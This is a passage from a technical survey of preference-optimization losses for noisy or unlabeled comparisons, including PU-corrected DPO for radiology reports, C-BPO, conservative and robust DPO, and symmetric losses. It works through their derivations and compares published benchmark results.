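As with images, the rejected responses most similar to the chosen one are both the most useful and the most likely to be good. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (2024) samples many responses to each prompt from the model, treats a reference response as chosen, and rejects only the samples dissimilar to it. It uses several rejected responses for each chosen one, and argues that under certain conditions extra negatives can substitute for extra preference pairs. Filtering by similarity lowers the share of false negatives without needing τ, but it also discards useful negatives that are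 similar to the reference but worse.

Suppose that τ is 0.3, and that 60% of good responses and 20% of bad ones closely resemble the chosen response. Then 56% of the close responses are good, compared with 18% of the rest. Suppose also that the close pairs have a margin of 0 and an update weight of 0.5, while the others have a margin of 3 and a weight of 0.05. If the chosen response is good, each false negative is a tie and has no effect on average, so the useful update per pair is 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22 for the close pairs and 0.82 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the others (all derived).

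Hard rejected responses can therefore be worth using even when most of them are false negatives, as long as the false negatives are ties and there are enough pairs to average out the noise. If the chosen response is bad, the good rejected responses make reversed pairs, and 56% of the close pairs train the model in the wrong direction with the full weight of 0.5. Filtering out similar responses makes more sense when we doubt that the chosen response is good.

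Selecting hard responses also raises τ, in this example from 0.3 to 0.56 for the close pairs. *Trading Hard Negatives and True Negatives* (2022) adapts the debiased contrastive loss to recommender systems, where the same conflict arises.

### Missing findings in chest X-ray reports

In August 2026, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues published a preference loss with a PU correction in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*. Radiologists' reports often omit minor findings, so a model that learns from them may learn to omit the findings too. Kobayashi and colleagues first had two radiologists check existing reports, which had left out 44% of enlarged hearts (cardiomegaly), 38% of partly collapsed lungs (atelectasis) and 11% of cases of fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). These figures may be too high, since a finding counted as present if either radiologist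 thought it at least probable.

The PU-DPO method starts with a report written by the model in training. A separate language model edits it to agree with the radiologist's report, then produces one version that mentions a particular finding and another that omits it. If the radiologist mentioned the finding, the first version is better. If not, it is unclear which version is better, because the finding may be absent or unreported.

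Let z be the margin of the version with the finding over the version without it, and let τ be the share of all X-rays in which the finding is present (the paper calls it α). The loss is

τ · R⁺ₚ + max{0, R⁻ₓ − τ · R⁻ₚ},

where R⁺ₚ is the average of −log σ(z) over X-rays whose reports mention the finding, R⁻ₚ is the average of −log σ(−z) over the same X-rays, and R⁻ₓ is the average of −log σ(−z) over all X-rays. Here the mixture is a mixture of X-rays instead of responses, and the errors it corrects are reversed pairs, not ties.

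In the paper's worked example, 60% of a batch of 64 X-rays show the finding, but only 32 reports mention it, which leaves about six hidden cases. The model prefers to mention the finding with probability 0.9 when it is present and 0.2 when it is absent. With perfect labels, the X-rays that show the finding would push the model towards mentioning it with a strength of 0.06. Under PU-DPO, the labelled cases push towards mentioning it with a strength of 0.15 and the hidden cases push the other way with a strength of 0.09, which gives the same net push of 0.06. With the paper's formula for ordinary DPO, the two strengths are 0.10 and 0.18, so the net push is towards omitting a finding that is present (derived).

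In a controlled test, Kobayashi and colleagues deleted a share of the true mentions at random and trained MedGemma, a medical model that reads images, with τ set to its correct value of 0.5. They compared PU-DPO with DPO and with Dr-DPO, a variant that gives less weight to high-loss pairs. The table shows F1, with sensitivity in brackets. Sensitivity is the share of real findings that the model reports, and F1 combines it with the share of reported findings that are real.

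| Finding | Mentions deleted | DPO | Dr-DPO | PU-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0% | 0.83 (0.75) | 0.84 (0.76) | 0.84 (0.76) |
| Pleural effusion | 20% | 0.80 (0.69) | 0.79 (0.68) | 0.84 (0.76) |
| Pleural effusion | 30% | 0.81 (0.73) | 0.76 (0.63) | 0.84 (0.76) |
| Cardiomegaly | 0% | 0.82 (0.77) | 0.82 (0.77) | 0.83 (0.80) |
| Cardiomegaly | 20% | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.81 (0.75) | 0.83 (0.81) |
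| Cardiomegaly | 30% | 0.77 (0.68) | 0.78 (0.69) | 0.82 (0.78) |

PU-DPO's scores hardly changed as the omissions increased. But the experiments used a single random seed, and DPO's partial recovery on pleural effusion at 30% suggests that results vary by a point or more between training runs.

F1 depends on the choice of τ. With 20% of pleural effusion mentions deleted, setting τ to 0.4 lowered F1 from 0.84 to 0.79, while setting it to 0.6 raised it to 0.86. The paper gives conflicting advice, describing a low estimate as safe in the main text but favoring a slightly high one in the appendix.

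The formula explains why τ = 0.4 did so badly. When τ equals the share of X-rays whose reports mention the finding, the correction cancels and leaves ordinary DPO (derived). Deleting a fifth of the mentions leaves that share at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and ordinary DPO scored 0.80, almost the same as the correction with τ = 0.4. A lower τ would be worse than no correction because it would give too little weight to the known findings.

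Kobayashi and colleagues then trained three models with PU-DPO on real reports from two hospital datasets, using estimated values of τ. Across three findings, PU-DPO had a higher F1 than DPO on the same pairs in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other. The average gain was 1.7 points and the largest was 5.3 (averages derived). Part of the gain came from reporting findings more readily. For LLaVA-Rad on the CheXpert dataset, switching from DPO to PU-DPO raised sensitivity for the three findings from 0.77 to 0.79 but lowered the share of healthy cases correctly left unmarked from 0.85 to 0.82.

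Five radiologists labelled a smaller test set of 500 X-rays, which shows whether the models found cases that the original reports had missed. PU-DPO recovered more missed cases of atelectasis than DPO did, but not more of cardiomegaly. The correction assumes that reported cases are a random sample of all cases. A statistical test on the images rejected this assumption for cardiomegaly (p = 0.016) because the reported and unreported cases looked different, which is consistent with PU-DPO's failure on that condition. The test found no difference for the other two conditions, although only 20 unreported cases of pleural effusion were available. The set of 500 X-rays is small, and the paper doesn't claim statistically certain gains on it.

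### Learning one user's style

C-BPO, from *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026), applies the correction to personalization, where the aim is to make a model write like a particular user. The user's own past texts serve as good examples, and other people's texts serve as the unlabeled pool. Treating the pool as bad would penalize qualities that everyone shares, such as staying on topic.

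The texts answer different prompts, so C-BPO compares each one's reward with a common reference point δ instead of comparing two responses. It tracks the average rewards of the user's texts and of the pool separately and sets δ halfway between them. The loss is

P⁺ + max{0, U⁻ − τ · P⁻} / (1 − τ),

where P⁺ averages −log σ(r − δ) over the user's texts, P⁻ averages −log σ(δ − r) over the same texts, and U⁻ averages −log σ(δ − r) over the pool. Again τ replaces the paper's α.

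Ma and colleagues tested this on five writing tasks with Mistral-7B. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the user wrote. OPPU imitates the user's texts. KTO and BCO learn from texts marked good or bad and treat the pool as bad. CoPE uses DPO with rejected responses that it selects from samples.

| Task | OPPU | KTO | BCO | CoPE | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
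| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.392 | 0.398 |
| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.353 |
| Forum posts | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.205 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.519 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO scored below plain imitation on every task, as expected if false negatives were doing harm. C-BPO scored highest on all five tasks, although CoPE was slightly better on forum posts by a second measure, ROUGE-L (0.120 compared with 0.118). Comparing C-BPO with BCO is the most informative because their losses are so similar, but C-BPO also changes how δ is computed, so the subtraction may not account for the whole gain.

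The best τ was higher when the pool came from users whose writing resembled the target user's, and lower when it came from very different users. This supports varying τ with the data. Ma and colleagues treat τ as a measure of overlap between writing styles. It isn't literally a share of good samples here, since none of the target user's texts are in the pool, so the proof that the correction is unbiased doesn't strictly cover this use.

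### No test yet on a model's own marks

Neither PU-DPO nor C-BPO has been tested on pairs that a model marked by its own vote or judgement, and there seems to be no published test of any other PU-corrected preference loss on such pairs. PU-DPO edits the model's own reports, but the marks come from radiologists. C-BPO relies on who wrote each text.

The closest methods for machine-made labels also need some human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a smaller set of human-labelled pairs to correct DPO's loss on a large AI-labelled set. *DeDPO* (2026) does something similar for image generators. It computes the loss with AI labels on all pairs, then adds the human-label loss minus the AI-label loss on the pairs that have both. This is unbiased however poor the AI labels are, but the correction relies on human labels and doesn't use τ. *Quantifying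 and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) applies PU learning to a judge's verdicts, but its known positives are verdicts that agree with a human's, and it audits the judge instead of training a model on the pairs.

Math problems with known answers would allow a direct test. Researchers could label pairs by vote, hide the correct answers during training, and use them afterwards to compute the true τ for each prompt. Comparing the correction using the true τ with the correction using the vote's estimate of τ would separate errors in τ from errors in the chosen responses.

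## Conservative and robust DPO

The PU correction requires the share of good samples for each prompt and a supply of responses known to be good. Two simpler changes to DPO need only one number for the whole dataset, the noise rate ε. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's creators, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a short note in 2023, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues followed with robust DPO (rDPO) in 2024. Both methods assume random noise, with ε below one half. Their formulas are similar, but cDPO weakens the model's preference for the chosen response, while rDPO strengthens it.

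### Two losses from one swap

Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for DPO's loss on a pair as marked. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the sign of the margin, so the loss on the swapped pair is ℓ(−m). The two methods combine these losses in different ways:

cDPO = (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m),

rDPO = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0, both are ordinary DPO.

cDPO is a form of label smoothing, which classifiers used long before DPO. As *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes it, the target probability for the marked preference becomes 1 − ε instead of 1. It is also easy to try. A reply to athirdpath's forum question, *Question about cDPO*, points out that the training library TRL offers it through an argument called label_smoothing.

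Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO from the probability of a noisy label. If the model assigns probability σ(m) to the marked preference and labels are flipped at random with probability ε, the probability of seeing that label is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). The natural loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, which is never larger than the cDPO loss, by Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm is concave. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) gives the same derivation.

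The bound can be loose. With ε = 0.2 and a margin of 10, the natural loss is 0.22 and the cDPO loss is 2.00 (derived). Minimising the two losses also gives different models. Averaged over noisy labels, the natural loss is lowest when σ(m) equals the clean probability P, but the cDPO loss is not (derived).

Both formulas become simpler because ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = m. Substituting this gives

cDPO = ℓ(m) + ε · m,

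rDPO = ℓ(m) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] · m (both derived).

So cDPO adds a penalty proportional to the margin, while rDPO subtracts an amount proportional to it.

### Why rDPO is right on average

Let m be the margin of the response that won the clean comparison. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and rDPO's loss is [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)]/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε the label is reversed, the margin as marked is −m, and the loss is [(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − εℓ(m)]/(1 − 2ε). In the average of the two,

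- ℓ(m) has the coefficient [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1,
- ℓ(−m) has the coefficient [−(1 − ε)ε + ε(1 − ε)]/(1 − 2ε) = 0.

The expected loss is therefore ℓ(m), the loss on the clean label.

The table works through an example with ε = 0.2 and m = 2, where the clean loss is 0.127 (all figures derived).

| Loss | Label correct (80%) | Label reversed (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.527 |
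| cDPO | 0.527 | 1.727 | 0.767 |
| rDPO | −0.540 | 2.794 | 0.127 |

Only rDPO recovers 0.127 on average, because a negative loss on correct labels offsets a large positive loss on reversed labels. Its loss has a standard deviation of 1.33 across labels, compared with 0.80 for DPO. With ε = 0.4, rDPO's standard deviation would be 4.9, so a small batch would give a poor estimate of an average near 0.13 (derived).

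The proof doesn't depend on the form of ℓ. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that the same correction applies to reward models and to variants of DPO that use a hinge or squared loss.

### How strongly each loss pushes

The three losses change the probabilities in the same direction as DPO's update formula and differ only in the weight that replaces σ(−m). Differentiating the simplified formulas gives

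- DPO: σ(−m)
- cDPO: σ(−m) − ε
- rDPO: σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

A positive weight raises the margin and a negative weight lowers it (weights in the table derived).

| Loss | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
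| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

cDPO stops raising the margin when σ(−m) = ε, which is at

m = log((1 − ε)/ε).

The cDPO loss is lowest at a margin of 2.20 for ε = 0.1, 1.39 for ε = 0.2 and 0.41 for ε = 0.4 (derived). If the margin grows beyond that value, training reduces it. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, training stops widening the margin once the chosen response has gained 22 more in log-probability than the rejected one. *Two Minds Better Than One* similarly describes cDPO as training to a fixed distance from the reference model. A reversed pair can still teach the model the wrong order, but only up to the same margin.

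rDPO has no such limit. Its weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), so it keeps pushing even on pairs that the model already ranks confidently as marked. The extra weight applies to reversed pairs too, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO moves the model more aggressively in the wrong direction on those. It relies on correctly marked pairs being the majority.

At the start of training, all margins are zero and the three losses give updates that differ only in size. With ε = 0.2, cDPO's update is 0.6 times as large as DPO's, and rDPO's is 1.67 times as large. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel constant factors like these, so the three methods should train almost identically until the margins spread out (derived).

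The averages show more clearly what cDPO does to noisy data. Assume that the better response always wins a clean comparison, and let z be its margin over the worse one. Averaged over correct and reversed labels, the push on z is

- DPO: σ(−z) − ε
- cDPO: σ(−z) − 2ε(1 − ε)
- rDPO: σ(−z), as with clean labels (all derived).

If pairs go through two independent rounds of random flips, each at rate ε, a share 2ε(1 − ε) of them end up reversed. At ε = 0.2 this share is 32%, so the margin that minimizes the average loss is the same for cDPO on data with 20% noise as for DPO on data with 32% noise. With 20% noise, the optimal margin is 1.39 for DPO and 0.75 for cDPO if the better response always wins clean comparisons. If it wins only 90% of them, the optimal margin is 1.05 for DPO, 0.59 for cDPO and 2.20 for rDPO, and the rDPO margin equals the optimum for DPO on clean data (derived).

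cDPO therefore doesn't undo the noise on average. Any benefit has to come from limiting how much the model can learn from a single label, which matters when a model would otherwise memorise reversed pairs. Liang and colleagues argue that label smoothing can reduce the harm only marginally, because the noisy pairs still take part in training.

### A training loss without a lower bound

Most preference datasets contain each pair only once, with one label. A model flexible enough to set each pair's margin separately can then lower rDPO's training loss without limit by increasing the margins. At ε = 0.2, the loss on a pair is −3.3 at a margin of 10 and −33 at a margin of 100 (derived). A model that has memorised every label, including the reversed ones, can reach these values as easily as one that has learned the true preferences. Ordinary DPO also favours ever larger margins, but its loss can't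 go below zero and its gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

Kiryo and colleagues found the same weakness in PU learning, where training could also lower the objective by increasing a subtracted loss. In rDPO the subtracted term is εℓ(−m)/(1 − 2ε), which grows with the margin. A negative average rDPO loss over the training set is a warning sign, since the clean loss it estimates can't be negative.

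Their remedy, a floor at zero, could apply to the average loss over a large batch. It would not work on single pairs, because in rDPO the negative losses on correctly marked pairs have to balance the large losses on reversed ones. On small batches, random variation alone would often trigger the floor (derived).

The theory in *Provably Robust DPO* avoids the problem by assuming that the model's outputs are bounded, which also bounds the margins. Its bound on the model's error is proportional to 1/γ, where γ is the smallest slope that σ can have within the allowed range. Raising the limit in the paper's formula for γ from 2 to 10 makes the error bound about 2,300 times as large (derived). In real training, the limited number of steps and the parameters shared between pairs also restrain the margins, but neither is part of the loss.

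With a squared loss, the problem disappears. One of DPO's relatives, IPO, minimises (m − ½)². Applying the rDPO correction to it gives

m² + ¼ − m/(1 − 2ε),

which is lowest at m = 1/[2(1 − 2ε)]. For ε = 0.2, the correction simply moves the target margin from 0.5 to 0.83 (derived). It still makes reversed pairs push harder in the wrong direction, but no pair can lower the loss indefinitely.

### What the guarantee covers

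Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in rDPO's learned parameters is at most of the order

[1/(γβ(1 − 2ε))] · √(d/n),

where n is the number of pairs and d the number of parameters. Under further conditions, the gap in reward between the trained model and the best one shrinks at the same rate. To keep the same bound, the number of pairs has to grow by 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for detecting the weakened signal in noisy labels: 2.8 at ε = 0.2 and 25 at ε = 0.4.

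The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- ε is known and below one half, and flips don't depend on the content of the pair.
- Clean preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one.
- The starting model's responses cover the features that matter. If it never produces a certain kind of response, the pairs carry no information about it.
- The model is log-linear, which for a language model roughly means training only the last layer. For general neural networks, the bound includes a term that doesn't vanish as n grows.

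Even for the last layer, the bound is too loose to predict results, because in Llama-2-7B that layer has about 131 million weights, far more than the number of pairs in a typical preference dataset (derived). The bound is useful for its dependence on ε.

Self-generated pairs satisfy some of these assumptions better than others. The theory assumes that the starting model writes both responses, which is true of voting and self-rewarding methods in their first round. However, voting and judging errors aren't random, and a single flip rate doesn't account for ties. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also notes that cDPO and rDPO treat every comparison alike, whereas many newer losses are designed to distinguish doubtful pairs from reliable ones.

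### The original experiments

The first test in *Provably Robust DPO* was close to self-generated training. GPT-2-large, fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews, wrote four continuations of the first 20 tokens of each review, which gave six pairs per review. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, giving more positive ones higher scores, and the experimenters kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They then flipped 40% of the labels and trained the same model on 10,000 pairs. The table shows the average score of the reviews that the trained models wrote. Training on clean labels reaches 0.99.

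| Training | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

rDPO removed all the visible damage, while cDPO ended below ordinary DPO. The formulas offer a plausible explanation. At ε = 0.4, the average optimum is a margin of 0.41 for DPO and only 0.08 for cDPO, so cDPO should hardly leave the reference model (derived). A lower β might have offset part of this.

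Smoothing did help in a related test, where the experimenters trained a separate reward model on the noisy labels and then used reinforcement learning. The average score was 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss. One difference is that a smoothed reward model can still rank responses correctly when their scores are close together, and reinforcement learning can follow that ranking.

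These results come from conditions that favour rDPO. The noise was random by construction, and the task was so easy that clean training came close to the maximum score.

The second test used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues without adding any flips. Since the true noise rate was unknown, the experimenters tried rDPO with ε set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, compared accuracies on part of the test set, and chose 0.1, which they also used for cDPO. A language model then compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's chosen responses. The reported figures are each method's improvement in win rate over the model before preference training.

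| Model | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 22.20% | 18.34% | 24.32% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.78% | 39.16% | 51.20% |

The order is the same for both models, although a different judge scored each. But the comparison wasn't quite even, because the experimenters chose ε for its effect on rDPO, and cDPO might have done better with another value. The best ε was also the smallest one they tried, so a smaller correction might have worked as well.

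### Results in later papers

Later papers use cDPO and rDPO as baselines for their own methods and report much weaker results for them. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the most relevant comparison for self-generated pairs in *RE-PO*. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on responses sampled from the models themselves and added no label flips. The scores are AlpacaEval 2 win rates, length-controlled first and raw second.

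| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 / 16.5 | 29.7 / 29.9 |
| DPO | 28.5 / 28.6 | 40.8 / 42.9 |
| DPO with label smoothing (cDPO) | 29.7 / 27.5 | 41.3 / 42.6 |
| rDPO | 28.1 / 29.1 | 37.3 / 35.4 |

Smoothing slightly raised the length-controlled rate and slightly lowered the raw rate on both models. rDPO matched DPO on Mistral but scored 3.5 and 7.5 points lower than DPO on Llama. Cao and colleagues also added smoothing to three other preference losses. Across all four losses and both models, smoothing raised the length-controlled rate in four cases and lowered it in four, so there is no sign of a dependable benefit.

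Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) ran a broader comparison in *PLC-DPO*. They trained three models on UltraFeedback, a large set of machine-scored responses, again without added label flips. A reward model compared the trained models' answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO, so a 50% win rate means no difference. The table shows win rates averaged over seven sets of prompts (averages derived).

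| Model | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 46.4% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5% | 48.3% |

cDPO was worse than DPO on all three models, and rDPO was at best about equal. In a wider test with 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, rDPO averaged 55.5%, the second-best result among six methods. But one dataset, HH-Golden, accounts for its whole advantage. rDPO averaged 78.9% there and 47.1% on the remaining combinations (the latter derived).

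HH-Golden takes prompts from Anthropic's dialogues and replaces the preferred responses with higher-quality ones, so few of its pairs should be reversed. If rDPO did well there, noise correction is probably not the reason. rDPO may have benefited from continuing to widen the margin between the two responses after DPO's gradient weight had become small, which helps when nearly every label is right.

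The results with added noise are the most surprising, because rDPO was designed for this setting. Cho and colleagues flipped labels in two other datasets and compared each method with DPO trained on the same flipped data. With Qwen2.5-7B, rDPO's average win rates on three benchmarks were as follows:

| Dataset | No added flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar-60k | 48.3% | 44.4% | 48.1% |
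| ORPO-mix-40k | 50.0% | 40.2% | 41.5% |

In another test, the smaller Qwen model was trained with rDPO on UltraFeedback with some labels flipped, then compared with a model trained with DPO on the original labels. The rDPO model's win rate fell from 49.4% with 5% of labels flipped to 26.9% with 30% flipped. The test used only 80 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, but the 22.5-point drop is much larger than that.

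These figures conflict with the IMDb result, and it isn't clear how much weight they deserve. Cho and colleagues don't report the ε they used. Their review of earlier work cites *Provably Robust DPO* for its robust loss, but their list of baselines credits rDPO to a different 2024 paper, on reducing length bias in DPO. They may have cited the wrong paper or tested the wrong method.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives a formula for rDPO with a plus sign and no division by 1 − 2ε, which is actually cDPO. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) gives the version with a minus sign. Because the two losses change the margin in opposite directions, a benchmark row labelled "rDPO" is hard to interpret without its formula and ε.

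The researchers also had an interest in strong results for their own methods and may have tuned the baselines less carefully. Even so, two independent groups found no consistent gain from either loss on data without added flips. The evidence that rDPO can undo a large amount of noise still comes mainly from the IMDb experiment, where the noise was random and the experimenters set its rate.

### What a wrong ε costs

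Suppose the true flip rate is ε but the loss uses a different value, a, also below one half. For two responses whose clean preference probability is P, the average losses are lowest at

cDPO: σ(m) = ½ + (P − ½)(1 − 2ε)(1 − 2a),

rDPO: σ(m) = ½ + (P − ½)(1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2a) (both derived).

If the right-hand side for rDPO reaches 1, no finite margin is optimal. The table shows the optimal margins for P = 0.9 and a true flip rate of 20%. With clean labels, the optimal margin is 2.20.

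| Value of ε in the loss | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 3.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | none |

All figures in the table are derived. The better response ranks first in every row, so a wrong ε affects how far the model moves rather than which response it favours. For rDPO, overestimating ε is much more dangerous than underestimating it. If ε is too low, part of the noise remains, but the result is still closer to the clean optimum than ordinary DPO's. If ε is even slightly too high, the odds implied by the margin can be several times too large, and from 0.26 upwards the average loss has no lower bound, even with unlimited data. With cDPO, overestimating ε only makes the model move less.

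Overestimating the noise rate is most dangerous for problems with one right answer. If the better response always wins a clean comparison, any overestimate leaves rDPO's average loss with no lower bound. At the correct rate, the average loss still favours ever larger margins, but it stays above zero and its gradient shrinks as the margin grows, as in DPO with clean labels (derived).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that noise rates from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise, but it gives no source, and this range barely overlaps with the 20% to 40% that Liang and colleagues cite from earlier studies. If the true rate were 35% and the loss assumed 10%, the noise would shrink the distance between the preference probability and one half to 30% of its clean value, and rDPO would restore it only to 37.5% (derived).

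For self-generated pairs, ties make even the correct noise rate ambiguous. In the earlier example of a judge with 80% accuracy, 39% of pairs were tied and 3.6% were reversed. If the model can tell tied pairs from clear ones, the relevant rate is the share of reversed pairs among the clear ones, 5.9%. If it can't, each tie counts as half a reversed pair and the rate is 23%. Using 5.9% when the model can't tell them apart raises the optimal margin only from 1.19 to 1.41, although the corrected loss should favour ever larger margins. Using 23% when it can makes the average loss on the clear pairs fall without limit (all derived). The same dataset can therefore need a small or a large correction, depending on whether the model can tell tied pairs from clear ones, which may change during training.

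## Losses that weigh each pair by how doubtful it looks

cDPO and rDPO apply one noise rate to every pair. Several newer methods instead give each pair a weight that depends on how doubtful its mark looks. Most of them use the margin as evidence, because a large negative margin means that the model ranks the pair against its mark. DPO gives such pairs the most weight, whereas these methods give them little weight or even train on the opposite mark.

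### Losses that cancel random flips

Let m be the margin of the truly better response, and suppose that a loss ℓ satisfies ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K for every m, where K is a constant. Such a loss is called symmetric. If random noise reverses each pair with probability ε, the expected loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε[K − ℓ(m)]

= (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK.

If a loss is symmetric, meaning ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is the same for every m, then noise at a rate ε below one half only multiplies the loss by a positive number and adds a constant. The same model therefore minimises the loss with or without noise, and we don't need to know ε. DPO's loss isn't symmetric, since ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is 1.39 at m = 0 and 3.10 at m = 3 (derived).

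In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace DPO's loss with a symmetric one and call the method SymPO. One choice is the sigmoid loss, σ(−m), for which K is 1. Another is the ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 at m = −1 to 0 at m = 1 and is flat elsewhere. Neither loss can go below zero, so SymPO avoids rDPO's problem of a training loss with no lower bound.

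The paper also covers noise that is more common in one direction. Let π be the share of pairs in which the first-listed response is better, ε₁ the flip rate for those pairs, and ε₂ the flip rate for the rest. Swapping the order of two responses reverses both the label and the sign of the reward difference, so the loss stays the same. We can therefore shuffle the order at random, after which the flip rate is the same for both positions:

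πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂.

In the paper's example, π is 0.8, ε₁ is 0 and ε₂ is 0.5, which gives a flip rate of 10%. The reduction is exact if the original order of the responses is independent of their content (derived).

Shuffling doesn't help when the label errors depend on the source of a response. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model. If GPT-4's answer is better in 80% of pairs, only 20% of the labels are wrong. But every label favours GPT-4, so the data contain no sign that the older model is ever better, and no loss can recover this (derived). The theorem excludes this case because it requires both flip rates to be below one half. SPIN has the same problem, since it always marks the reference as chosen.

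### What the sigmoid loss gives up

The sigmoid loss weights each pair by σ(m)σ(−m), while DPO weights it by σ(−m). The table also shows ROPO, described below, which is a compromise between the two. All weights are derived.

| Loss | m = −6 | m = −3 | m = 0 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Sigmoid | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| ROPO | 0.26 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

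At a margin of −3, the sigmoid loss gives a pair less than a fifth of the weight it had at the start of training. This helps when the pair's label is reversed, but it also means the model learns very little from a correctly labeled pair that it gets badly wrong. All margins start at zero, so a pair's margin reaches −3 only if training on other pairs moves it there. The early updates may therefore determine which pairs later get little weight.

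The sigmoid loss also doesn't distinguish weak preferences from strong ones. The average loss is lowest at an infinite margin whether the better response wins 51% or 99% of clean comparisons. Nishimori and colleagues prove that ranking the responses correctly is enough to improve on the reference model's expected reward, but their proof assumes unlimited data.

SymPO's theory doesn't cover ties, but their effect can be worked out from the loss formula. If a tied pair is labelled by a coin flip, its average sigmoid loss is ½ at every margin, so on average it has no effect on training and doesn't shrink the margins of other pairs. Biased labels do more harm. In the earlier example, where the longer response was chosen in 70 of 100 tied pairs, DPO's loss was lowest at a margin of 0.85. The sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin in favour of the longer response grows, so it turns a moderate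 bias towards length into an absolute preference (all derived).

Nishimori and colleagues first tested reward models on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit should win. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 58.3% with DPO's logistic loss. Accuracy fell less with two symmetric losses, from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss and from 92.2% to 70.8% with the ramp loss. Both drops still exceeded 20 points because a finite dataset doesn't average out the flips as the theorem requires. A third symmetric loss, the straight line 1 − m, reached only 77.7% without added flips.

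In the second test, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with reference answers, and the table shows the win rates.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| rDPO | 60.4% | 58.1% | 56.6% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss | 62.9% | 62.9% | 61.0% | 58.4% |
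| Ramp | 61.2% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 63.3% | 63.5% | 62.8% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss beat DPO's win rate by 5.2 points with 40% of labels flipped, but it already led by 3 points without added flips. That 3-point lead may partly reflect errors already in the data. rDPO was given the true rate of added flips and still did no better than DPO on the flipped data. On Anthropic's dialogues, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 1.3 points without added flips and 2.5 points at 40%. The win rates are averages over ten rounds of sampling answers, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

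### ROPO keeps some of DPO's loss

Liang and colleagues combine the two losses in ROPO:

[4α/(1 + α)²] · [−log σ(m) + α · σ(−m)].

In the main experiments α is 14, so the sigmoid part dominates. The leading factor scales the maximum weight to 1. For very negative margins, the weight levels off near 0.25 instead of falling to zero, so the model can still learn from a correct pair that it gets badly wrong.

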